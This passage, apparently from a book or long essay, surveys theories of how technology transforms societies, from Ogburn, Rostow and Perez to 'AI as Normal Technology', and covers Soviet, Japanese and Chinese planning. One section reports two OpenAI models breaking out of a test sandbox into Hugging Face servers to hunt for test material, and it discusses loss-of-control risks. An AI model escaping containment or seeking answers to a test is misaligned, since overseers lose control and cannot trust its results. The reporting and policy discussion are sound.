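He also asked why adjustment takes so long. Sometimes nobody has thought of a better arrangement, and sometimes people value the old one for its own sake. Often the people who suffer from a lag cannot end it themselves. Workers who lost fingers in machines, for example, depended on judges and legislators to change the law.

Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884 and Britain passed a compensation act in 1897. Their factories used much the same machines as American ones, so the length of a lag depends heavily on politics. Calling something a "lag" is also partly a judgement, because it implies that a society is late in making an adjustment it ought to make. An American employer in 1890 might have said that the law was working well. In a 1957 essay, Ogburn asked investigators to show that two parts of a culture had once fitted together and that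 a dated change in one had made the fit worse. Investigators can usually date the changes more easily than they can show how well the parts fitted.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in a decade. If that pace continued and the law again took forty years to adjust, as in Ogburn's example, the law would fall behind by four centuries of progress at the old rate.

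### Rostow's stages and Britain's slow start

In Rostow's five stages of growth, institutions develop both before and after the introduction of machines. In a traditional society, people apply little science to production, so output per head has a ceiling. In the second stage, the country develops the preconditions for take-off, such as better farming, roads, banks and an effective national government. Take-off follows, then a "drive to maturity" in which modern techniques spread to most industries, and finally an age of high mass consumption. Rostow thought a country reached maturity about sixty years after its take-off began.

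He set three conditions for take-off, and a country had to meet all of them:

- Investment roughly doubles as a share of national income.
- At least one substantial manufacturing industry grows very fast, as cotton did in Britain.
- A political, social and institutional framework exists, or quickly emerges, that carries the growth into the rest of the economy.

Rostow dated America's take-off to 1843–60 and Japan's to 1878–1900, both well after Britain's (1783–1802). His third condition is the hardest to test, because a historian can decide whether the right framework was in place by looking at whether growth continued. Historians could prove Rostow wrong only if they defined the framework without reference to the outcome.

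Economic historians have tested the first condition. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts recalculated the figures in 1985 and got about 1.3% and 2%. He also found that investment rose from around 6% of national income in 1760 to 8% in 1801 and just under 12% in 1831. Investment's share of income doubled, as Rostow said, but over some seventy years rather than twenty.

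The cotton industry grew very fast, but around 1800 it made up only about a twentieth of the economy. An industry of that size growing by 10% a year adds just half a percentage point to national growth. Steam power also had little effect on national growth at first, because few industries used it. An essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a hypothetical English labourer who lived from 1760 to 1820. He might have heard of steam engines while still digging ditches and hauling loads as he always had.

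Crafts's figures count against Rostow's sudden take-off, but they fit the broader idea that the pace of a revolution depends on how fast it spreads through the economy. The same arithmetic would apply to AI if it transformed programming and left most other work unchanged. It would apply less well if AI sped up research itself, because research can raise growth in every other industry.

### Perez on installation, crash and deployment

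The economist Carlota Perez attributes the delay to finance as well as law and habit. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the period since 1771 into five surges, each lasting roughly forty to sixty years. In the first phase of a surge, "installation", financiers pour money into the new technology, fund far more infrastructure than people can yet use profitably, and push share prices up until they crash. In the second phase, "deployment", the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share in the gains.

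| Start of the surge | Main technologies | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | Mechanised cotton, canals | 1793–97 | 1798–1829 |
| 1829, trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | Steam power, railways | 1848–50 | 1850–73 |
| 1875, Andrew Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | Steel, electricity, heavy engineering | 1893–95 | 1895–1918 |
| 1908, Ford's Model T | Cars, oil, mass production | 1929–33 (1943 in the US) | 1943–74 |
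| 1971, Intel's first microprocessor | Computers, telecommunications | From 2001 | Disputed |

A turning point comes between the two periods, when the crash has discredited the financiers and governments can change the rules. American factories of the 1920s could make more cars and refrigerators than people with insecure wages could buy. By the 1950s, unions, unemployment insurance, pensions and cheap mortgages had made millions of families financially secure enough to buy them. Perez thinks such reforms make a boom broad and lasting, but nothing guarantees that governments will pass them.

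This makes the theory much better at describing a surge than at timing one. It rests on only five cases. The turning points in the table last from two years to fourteen, and the fifth has lasted longer still. Perez later treated the fall in technology shares in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as two parts of one turning point, because the expected golden age had not arrived. If a turning point can last as long as governments fail to reform, a late golden age can never count against the theory.

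AI is difficult to place in the sequence. Perez has described it as a late development of the computing revolution, whereas Kishtainy considers it likely to be a separate general-purpose technology. If AI starts a surge of its own, Perez's theory implies a frenzy of investment and then a crash. The crash would not show that AI had failed. Britain's railways kept running after the panic of 1847, and new owners often made good use of lines that had ruined the original shareholders.

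### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known current version of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. They use "normal" to mean that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people can keep control of it, and that neither requires a technical breakthrough or drastic government action. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four steps, using a framework from the study of how innovations spread.

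| Step | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models. | Computing power, cost, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI. | Testing in places where mistakes are costly, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product. | The time people need to learn it and change their habits |
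| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, customs and laws change to suit it. | Redesign of workplaces, regulation, and reforms that need many people to agree |

The second step most separates Narayanan and Kapoor from writers who treat progress in AI as one thing. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests and the tests improved the driving, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Tests in the laboratory can also mislead. A program that the American company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, appeared accurate but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Its developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,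 which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that reliability is a separate obstacle from ability. An AI agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which makes it useful for those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

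Narayanan also thinks AI often speeds up work that was not the bottleneck. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody is accountable for. He estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the work, so a team would be only one and a half times as fast if it took no time. He thinks the other two parts may be growing.

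AI adoption can look faster than it is, because a company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, whereas households waited years for the price of a computer to fall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they first dismissed the feeling of an AI "tsunami" as a bias. They now think it has a real cause, because people have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it. But they insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A survey may find that most doctors use AI, for instance, but that count may include many who use it to transcribe dictated notes. The slowest step is reorganising work around the technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they rearranged the whole building around it.

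### Resilience or nonproliferation

If AI helps or harms people only when it is used, governments can intervene at many points after a model is built. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on how AI is used. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud, so they would rely mainly on spam filters, browsers and staff training for defence. They call this general approach resilience. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because it depends on a single line of defence and concentrates power.

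They do not think governments can find a compromise that works whether or not AI is a normal technology. Making powerful models freely available spreads power and helps defenders, which is good policy if AI is normal, but it could release something uncontrollable if AI is not. Restricting the models reduces that risk but concentrates power and makes defence harder.

Their evidence that ordinary regulation works is mixed, as they recognise. Among makers of self-driving cars, the more careful company, Waymo, has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and then shut down. But social media companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators were slow to act. Proving that a feed has harmed a teenager is much harder than seeing that a car has hit someone. The slow regulation of social media looks much like Ogburn's cultural lag.

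Slow institutions help the theory by holding back adoption, which gives people time to adapt, but they also pose a problem for it because they delay the laws, inspections and repairs that resilience requires. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, blame "sclerosis" in the American federal government for its failure to invest in resilience. They warn that without such investment, governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

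Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on reform than the original essay did. They announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and criticised two opposite attitudes: the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and the defence of existing professions and rules as if they should never change. They treated the slowness of clinical trials as a reason to ask whether people could make trials faster and still safe.

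### What the two camps agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, like "humans in the cloud". They also agree that if anyone built and deployed such AI within the next decade, the result would not be normal.

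Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a laboratory can build superintelligence. *AI 2027* describes it emerging in relative isolation, as the commentary *Lab vs. Life* points out, while Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need a long exchange with the outside world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that evidence against his view would include AI that trains on games and carries the skill over to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations of the real world.

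The statement also records that neither side expected AI to discover new science independently by early 2029. That was too cautious, at least for mathematics, where AI systems solved famous open problems during 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their theory predicts the fewest delays in mathematics, because proofs are easy to check and need no hospital or factory. Their fifty-year forecast about jobs depends on whether such progress spreads to work that is harder to check.

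Their attitude to self-improving AI has changed. In the guide of September 2025, they said they did not discuss it much because the important obstacles lie outside the AI system, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. A year later, Narayanan wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could end human control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. Short of such a loop, he expects people to remain in the process, doing work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over.

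### AI that helps with its own adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the main reply to the essay and disputes six of its claims. The first is that advanced AI will spread slowly. History is a doubtful guide here because adopting a technology takes a lot of work. Someone has to connect the new system to the old ones, write down what experienced staff know, redesign the procedures and train people to follow them. An electric motor could do none of this for a factory owner. AI that matched a good engineer or consultant could do a large part of it, and a firm might adopt it much as it hires a new employee, without first rebuilding its premises.

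This reply is strong against delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour, but weaker against delays caused by the need for permission and trust. AI can draft a safety case in an hour, but a regulator still has to accept it, and a law still needs votes. AI might even lengthen some delays, because a judge has more to read if both sides in a lawsuit can produce ten times as many documents.

Institutions can also fail to hold back change when economic pressure is strong. After the Black Death killed 30% to 50% of England's people, the government tried to freeze wages and imprison workers who changed jobs under the Statute of Labourers of 1351. According to the R Street Institute essay, enforcement failed because labour had become too valuable. A government that tries to hold back AI while rival countries or firms profit from it could face a similar problem.

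*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, argues against inferring AI's course from that of past technologies. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A slow start is weak evidence of continuity, since exponential and hyperbolic growth can look alike early on. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates forecasts of AI's direction from forecasts of the speed and scale of the change. Someone could therefore accept that AI will automate most research and still think hospitals will take decades to benefit.

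Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests a test that both sides could use. AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, and breaks the pattern if it overwhelms them within months. He observes that societies eventually absorbed even printing and nuclear weapons into new institutions.

### Power without diffusion

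A theory based on diffusion does not explain the impact of nuclear weapons well. They changed international politics in 1945, when one country had built only a handful, without any adoption by households or firms. AI could also have a large impact without wide adoption if a few people used it for a dangerous purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case against drastic controls on misuse depends instead on whether defenders can benefit from AI more than attackers do.

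They had already pointed out in the guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The evidence from cotton mills and electric factories supports only the economic argument. It shows why national output may respond slowly, but it is little help in predicting what a small group could do with a powerful system.

AI companies are the hardest case for the theory, because the same organisation invents the AI and puts it to use. Its researchers can start using a new model without customers, sales staff or, usually, a regulator's approval. If the model speeds up their research, the company could gain a great deal of power before the wider economy has changed much. In the statement published by Asterisk, both camps ask governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also want the public to be told quickly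 about new abilities, safety incidents and the methods companies use to control their models. Outsiders can regulate how hospitals and banks use AI by inspecting them, but they can learn what happens inside an AI laboratory only if the company tells them or the law gives them access.

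## The view that a state can plan the transformation

On paper, communist governments could see inside laboratories without a company's permission because the state owned the laboratories and the factories. From the 1950s their theorists argued that such a state could also decide what automation was for. Officials in Japan and China later made plans for an economy based on information. Like Rostow, these planners thought politics determines when a transformation begins, but they also thought a government could choose where it led.

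### Automation as a road to communism

In the Soviet bloc, "scientific-technical revolution" meant a change in which science overtakes labour and machinery as the main source of economic growth. The idea owed much to J. D. Bernal, an Irish-born physicist and Marxist historian of science. According to a scholarly text quoted in P2P Foundation's *Second Scientific Revolution as the Penetration of Science*, Bernal had the Stalinist planned economy in mind. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party promised to largely build communism by 1980, through a programme centred on science.

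Czechoslovakia's five-year plan, which began in 1961, collapsed, and output fell for the first time since the war. The party leadership turned to experts, and in 1965 the philosopher Radovan Richta began leading a team that studied how the scientific and technological revolution would change society. More than sixty researchers contributed to the team's report, *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966), according to an essay in Public Seminar.

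Richta distinguished automation from mechanisation. In a mechanised factory, machines do the cutting or weaving while large numbers of workers feed, watch and correct them. Automation removes those workers as well. Sensors first replace human observation, then feedback lets the equipment correct itself, and finally computers run the whole plant. Richta expected this to begin where production already ran continuously, as in power stations, refineries and cement works, and to spread from there to engineering workshops. He also considered standard accounting and record-keeping early candidates. Further ahead, he foresaw automata that could improve themselves and produce other automata, which is close to the loop Good had described in 1965.

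Richta estimated that automation would eliminate 80% to 90% of the manual work of his day. For a few decades many people would adjust and repair the equipment, and after that most work connected with production would resemble engineering. Because research depends on human ability, he thought that spending on education, health care and free time would eventually raise output more than spending on new factories. He expected automation to reverse the transfer of skill from worker to machine in the factories Marx described.

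Some of his forecasts were good. He expected agriculture to employ a few per cent of workers by 2000 and industry about a quarter. The United States came close to both figures, but in the Czech Republic, a decade after communism ended, industry still employed about two-fifths of workers. He did much worse on science. Experts he cited expected it to eventually employ at least a fifth of all workers, but researchers make up only about 1% of the workforce in rich countries today.

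Richta had two main reasons for thinking socialism better suited than capitalism to automation. The first was that a single capitalist firm gains by replacing its workers, but if every firm did so, they would lose the source of their profits. This argument depends on Marx's theory that profit comes from labour.

His second reason was that knowledge is hard to monopolise. Using American growth figures, he calculated that money spent on research raised national income three or four times as much as money spent on expanding production, though most of the gain went to society rather than the investor. Mainstream economists accept a version of this argument. It is one of the main reasons governments in market economies pay for basic research, but it is a weaker reason for the state to own factories.

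Richta did not think that existing planning could bring about the revolution. The text quoted by P2P Foundation describes him as struggling to rethink scientific planning in opposition to Stalin's model. He relied on the reforms of the economist Ota Šik, who wanted to give markets a larger role. He also wanted scientists to share in decisions that party officials had kept for themselves. In August 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the new leadership abandoned the reforms.

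### The Soviet record in computing

Computing is a fair test of what a state could achieve by planning, because automation depended on computers and the Soviet Union began well. In 1950 Sergei Lebedev's team near Kyiv was running one of the first stored-program computers in continental Europe. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, wrote to Khrushchev proposing that military computers also help run the civilian economy. The army removed him from his post, and he temporarily lost his party membership.

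Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. He designed a network to link a centre in Moscow to about 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. It would have let planners follow production as it happened instead of waiting for paper reports. Glushkov warned that without computers the planning bureaucracy would have to grow about fortyfold by 1980.

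The Politburo discussed the network in October 1970. The finance minister opposed it, apparently because his ministry stood to lose influence to the statistical office that would run it. By Glushkov's account, the minister said computers were already useful on poultry farms, where they switched on lights and music so that the hens laid more eggs. The Politburo approved a much smaller programme. Ministries built their own systems, most of which could not exchange data.

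Factory managers had their own reasons to resist. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and installing a computer interrupted production. Accurate records would also have revealed the spare capacity that managers were hiding from planners, who would then have raised the next year's target.

In 1967 Soviet officials decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of continuing with their own designs. The first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions.

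Western restrictions on selling advanced computers to the Soviet bloc explain some of its lag in computing. Soviet planners did build excellent rockets, but a rocket programme had one powerful customer that knew what it wanted and could refuse bad work. Computers had thousands of possible uses that nobody in Moscow could list in advance.

The American state was deeply involved in computing too. Its armed forces helped to create the internet and bought nearly all of the earliest integrated circuits. But American companies could then sell to anyone, and their customers found uses that the military had not thought of. The Soviet failure is therefore strong evidence against central administration as a way to spread a technology, but it provides little evidence about public funding of invention.

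A follower of Richta could reply, correctly, that his reformed socialism was never tried. But Šik's reforms were meant to work by giving enterprises more freedom, so if they had succeeded, economists would have had trouble deciding whether to credit the plan or the market.

### Japan's information society

Japanese writers reached similar conclusions about work without expecting the end of capitalism. In 1963 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao compared economic history to the growth of an embryo. He matched agriculture to the digestive organs, industry to the muscles, and the coming information industries to the brain and nerves. By the end of the decade "information society" was a common phrase in Japan, and government agencies were publishing reports on the idea.

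A computer-promotion institute produced the most ambitious plan in 1972, under the direction of the sociologist Yoneji Masuda. The plan's goal for 2000 was a society that valued intellectual creativity above material consumption. Like Richta, Masuda expected computers to give people more free time, and he hoped people would use it to form voluntary communities. The state would pay for the first experiments. One of them, at Higashi-Ikoma near Nara, connected about 150 homes to a two-way video service over optical fibre in 1978.

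The experiments worked technically but did not grow into a national network, and when the internet spread in the 1990s, Japan took it up later than the United States. The trade ministry did better with memory chips. Between 1976 and 1980 it brought rival manufacturers together for joint research, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the world market. Its next large project, which ran from 1982 into the 1990s, aimed to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and understand language. It produced working machines but no commercial success. Engineers had already known what a better memory chip would be and had to learn how to make it. But nobody knew how to build a reasoning machine, and the ministry had committed early to an approach based on formal logic.

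### China and the new technological revolution

China's leaders often said that their country had missed the Industrial Revolution. In October 1983 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" based on computers and genetic engineering would transform production around the end of the century. He drew on Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), which divided history into agricultural, industrial and information ages. Toffler thought that poor countries might reach the third age without passing fully through the second, and Zhao considered this "entirely new route" worth studying.

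Toffler had lectured in Beijing and Shanghai that January. His Chinese publisher had printed only 3,000 copies of the book, for restricted circulation, and had cut critical references to Marx. Party conservatives still saw the book as a threat, because it explained history by changes in technology rather than by class struggle, as Marx had. In February 1984 a propaganda bulletin said that Toffler's theory was plainly meant to replace the Marxist one. The authorities briefly banned the book, then let it circulate freely. Publishers had printed as many as a million copies by 1988, and in a 1986 survey of students nearly four-fifths said they had read it.

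Zhao's research groups prepared the way for the 863 Program, named after March 1986, when four scientists proposed it to Deng Xiaoping in a letter. A team of 124 experts chose fifteen projects, and the leadership approved a budget of ten billion yuan. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. Zhao warned that the task differed from building the atomic bomb under Mao, because nobody yet knew which technologies would be most useful. He wanted researchers to work across fields and to serve the economy first. He lost his post after he opposed martial law in 1989, and official histories gave Deng the credit.

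Over the following decades, China went through the industrial age rather than skipping it. It moved hundreds of millions of people from farms into factories, construction and services, and around 2010 it became the world's largest manufacturer. Those factories are a large part of why it is now strong in electronics. State research money helped, but so did foreign investment, export markets and competition between private companies, none of which Soviet planners had.

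### Whether there is only one path

Zhao, Richta and Masuda disagreed about who should lead, but they all assumed that every society was following the same path of development. The Hong Kong philosopher Yuk Hui rejects that assumption in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). The title refers to an essay by Martin Heidegger, who argued that modern technology makes people see everything, including themselves, as a stock of resources. Hui accepts much of this as an account of the West but denies that every culture has understood technical work this way.

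Hui calls the alternative "cosmotechnics", by which he means that people use technical activity to bring their moral order into harmony with the order they see in the cosmos, and that cultures do so in different ways. His Chinese examples concern the relation between *qi* (tools) and *dao* (the way of things). One is the story of Cook Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Daoism, in which the cook's skill is also a lesson in how to live. An ordinary cook wears out a knife every month, but Ding has used the same one for nineteen years because he understands how an ox is put together and guides the blade through the gaps between its joints.

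Hui thinks China lost this connection after its defeats in the Opium Wars. Reformers hoped to import Western machines and keep Chinese thought, assuming that tools were neutral. But Western ideas about nature, progress and time came with the machines, and the old moral order no longer had any part in technical life. On this view, the belief that all humanity is moving through fixed stages towards a singularity is itself a local idea, which spread around the world through European trade and conquest.

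Hui can accept that a chip obeys the same physics in Shenzhen as in California, because he agrees that all peoples extend their bodies and memories with tools. He disputes only that the tools must serve the same ends everywhere. Ellul's argument from competition is a harder objection to answer, because a country that designed its technology around harmony with the cosmos might lose markets or wars to one that designed for efficiency. Hui also gives few examples of what a modern machine built on other principles would look like. He does not want governments to turn his idea into nationalism, and he criticises Japanese philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s whose search for an alternative to Western modernity ended in support for war.

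### China's plans for AI

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, whose main targets are for the spread of AI. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, on the way to an "intelligent society" by 2035. Targets like these carry a risk familiar from Soviet planning, because officials can meet them by counting every phone that has a chatbot on it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, such a count would measure deployment rather than diffusion.

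In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, Zhou (2026) describes AI much as Richta described automation, as a tool that people create and a force that raises production. Planners are most involved in the infrastructure. Zhou cites a forecast that the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 in 2025, and reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on expansion. A Chinese state programme steers data centres towards regions rich in renewable energy.

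The models themselves come from competing companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Meanwhile, the United States has moved some way towards state direction. According to Zhou, the Treasury Secretary has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a government-designated vehicle.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the loss-of-control dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic. In July 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a commentary on an incident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability, two of the company's models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for material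 about the test. The commentary, Zhong's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong criticised America's market-led policy for neglecting safety and Europe for regulating too strictly, and called for governing AI faster but on no account giving up the technology.

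The journal itself then published a stronger warning on 16 November. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, reports the analyst Matt Sheehan's judgement that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about this risk. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay may express the journal's own view without any change in policy. The warning was evidently no slip, since the editors repeated it word for word eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*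 (2026), a shortened version for the website.

Qing attributes the danger partly to what Ogburn would have called cultural lag. AI changes much faster than countries can negotiate technical standards, which can take years. In 2026, according to the essay, flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries while governments followed incompatible rules for reporting them. Qing wants shared tools for detecting risks, early warning and emergency response systems, and firm safety limits. Each country would choose its own form of regulation, and cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

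These are sensible ways to build trust, but they do not directly address the danger Qing describes, which could arise inside a single company's data centre. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down, and the essay opens by calling AI a strategic technology. Chinese companies are working on the feedback loop itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The Chinese government has more power than most to stop such a project, but also a strong reason not to, because it wants its companies to catch up with American rivals.

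## The view that the take-off story reflects belief and interest

Expecting an AI take-off gives governments a reason to spend money on AI, and companies that need money have a reason to predict one. Some critics therefore ask why people believe the take-off story, as well as whether it is true. One group thinks believers inherited the story from Christianity, which taught people to expect history to end in salvation. Another thinks the story lasts because it serves the people who build and sell technology.

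### Progress as secularised salvation

Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, made the religious argument in *Meaning in History* (1949). Greek and Roman historians mostly saw history as a cycle of rise and decline, so they had no reason to ask where it was heading. Jews and Christians believed that God was leading it to a final goal. Löwith worked backwards from the nineteenth century to the Bible to show that modern thinkers had kept the shape of this belief after giving up God. One link was Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, with the last still to come. Löwith saw a similar pattern in Karl Marx, whose working class suffers and then redeems humanity. He thought that believers in progress still expected the good ending Christians had expected, but without God's promise they no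 longer had grounds for it.

Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the idea of progress could resemble Christian teaching without descending from it. In Christian teaching, God ends history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress expect something they already see happening to continue. Blumenberg traced the idea instead to early modern astronomers, who corrected old tables by comparing observations made centuries apart and so learned that knowledge grows through the work of many generations.

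Blumenberg accepted that later thinkers had inflated the modest idea of progress into a law of all history. Christianity had accustomed people to having an answer to the question of where history was going. When they stopped believing that answer, they still felt obliged to give one, so they turned to progress. He called this "reoccupation".

By his test, Good's intelligence explosion is an ordinary claim about progress, because it begins when engineers build a machine. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns looks more like reoccupation, because it makes a claim about the purpose of the universe that a trend in computer hardware cannot support. Fisher and Severini report that Kurzweil extends the law back to the Big Bang, finds the "purpose" of technological change in the spread of order, and calls the singularity our "destiny".

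### Religious hopes among engineers

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble made the more direct claim that inventors themselves had religious aims. He began with John Scotus Eriugena, a ninth-century philosopher who, in Noble's reading, taught that the mechanical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam lost. Noble traced this idea through the monasteries and Francis Bacon to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. Some of his evidence is striking, such as the Apollo 8 crew reading aloud from Genesis while orbiting the Moon on Christmas Eve 1968.

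But most engineers in Christian countries were Christians, so a historian would find religious language in their papers whatever their reasons for inventing. Noble needed cases in which faith changed what engineers built. China developed printing, gunpowder and the compass without a doctrine of Adam's fall, and the officially atheist Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found four features that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec share with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Writers in both groups divide the world into good and bad, feel out of place in it, expect a far better one soon, and expect to live there in new and purer bodies. In the modern version, people escape their bodies by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also spent time at Carnegie Mellon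 University's Robotics Institute, where most researchers gave such ideas little thought. He argued that the books nevertheless brought the field prestige and money.

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a personal hope behind a forecast. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has said that his interest in future technology began with his father's death in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and hopes an AI will one day combine them with DNA and memories to recreate his father. Yet his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000 came true in 1997. He was less accurate about his own survival, saying in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. Two forecasts are not a fair sample, but they are a reason to look for bias where a forecaster most wants a particular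 result.

Some believers accept the religious link openly. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Accelerating Change* connects faster innovation with a passage of Mormon scripture about knowledge arriving like a flood. Mormons teach that people can progress towards divinity, and the association thinks God may once have done the same, so technology that increases human abilities could be part of that progress. However, the association rejects the idea that acceleration alone saves anyone. People have to direct it, and to do so they need "wisdom and compassion as much as" power. A religious view of acceleration therefore need not treat it as inevitable, and these believers are less fatalistic than a secular forecaster who thinks nobody can stop AI.

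*Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* (Azaïs, 2025) focuses mainly on what the take-off story hides. Following Ellul, Azaïs argues that the story of a machine turning on its makers distracts people from how they already adapt themselves to machines. The story also groups together very different techniques, such as satellite navigation, chatbots, tumour detection and autonomous weapons.

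In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments that tested whether the story distracts people from the present harms of AI. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, some of whom read news headlines about AI destroying humanity. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result counts against the simplest version of the claim that the story is a distraction. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may have to choose which risks to address.

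### How social groups choose a design

Sociologists looked for human interests in the design of machines. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to argue against the idea that the best design wins on its merits. The standard bicycle of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel with the rider perched above it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Many women and older men considered it dangerous, and a woman in a long skirt could hardly ride it. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretive flexibility" for the way the same object could be a success to one group and a failure to another.

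John Dunlop's air-filled tyre of 1888 had a similar history. Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to win races. By 1898, nineteen years after the first low bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, nearly everyone had settled on low wheels and air tyres. This looks like steady improvement towards the modern bicycle only in hindsight, because the groups did not agree at the time on what problem a bicycle was supposed to solve.

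Efficiency depends on the goal. Ellul could have replied that the faster tyre won, but speed decided the outcome only because people accepted a race as the test. AI companies compete on tests of mathematics and programming, and they might have built different systems if their customers had cared most about reliability.

Winner attacked this school in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He complained that the sociologists explained where a design came from but ignored what it did to people's lives. A study of this kind could explain why a factory installed a certain machine but leave out what happened to the workers it replaced. He also argued that the sociologists overlooked groups that had no say in the design, paid little attention to deeper pressures such as the reverse adaptation he had described in 1977, and avoided judging whether the outcome was good.

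### Determinism in American politics

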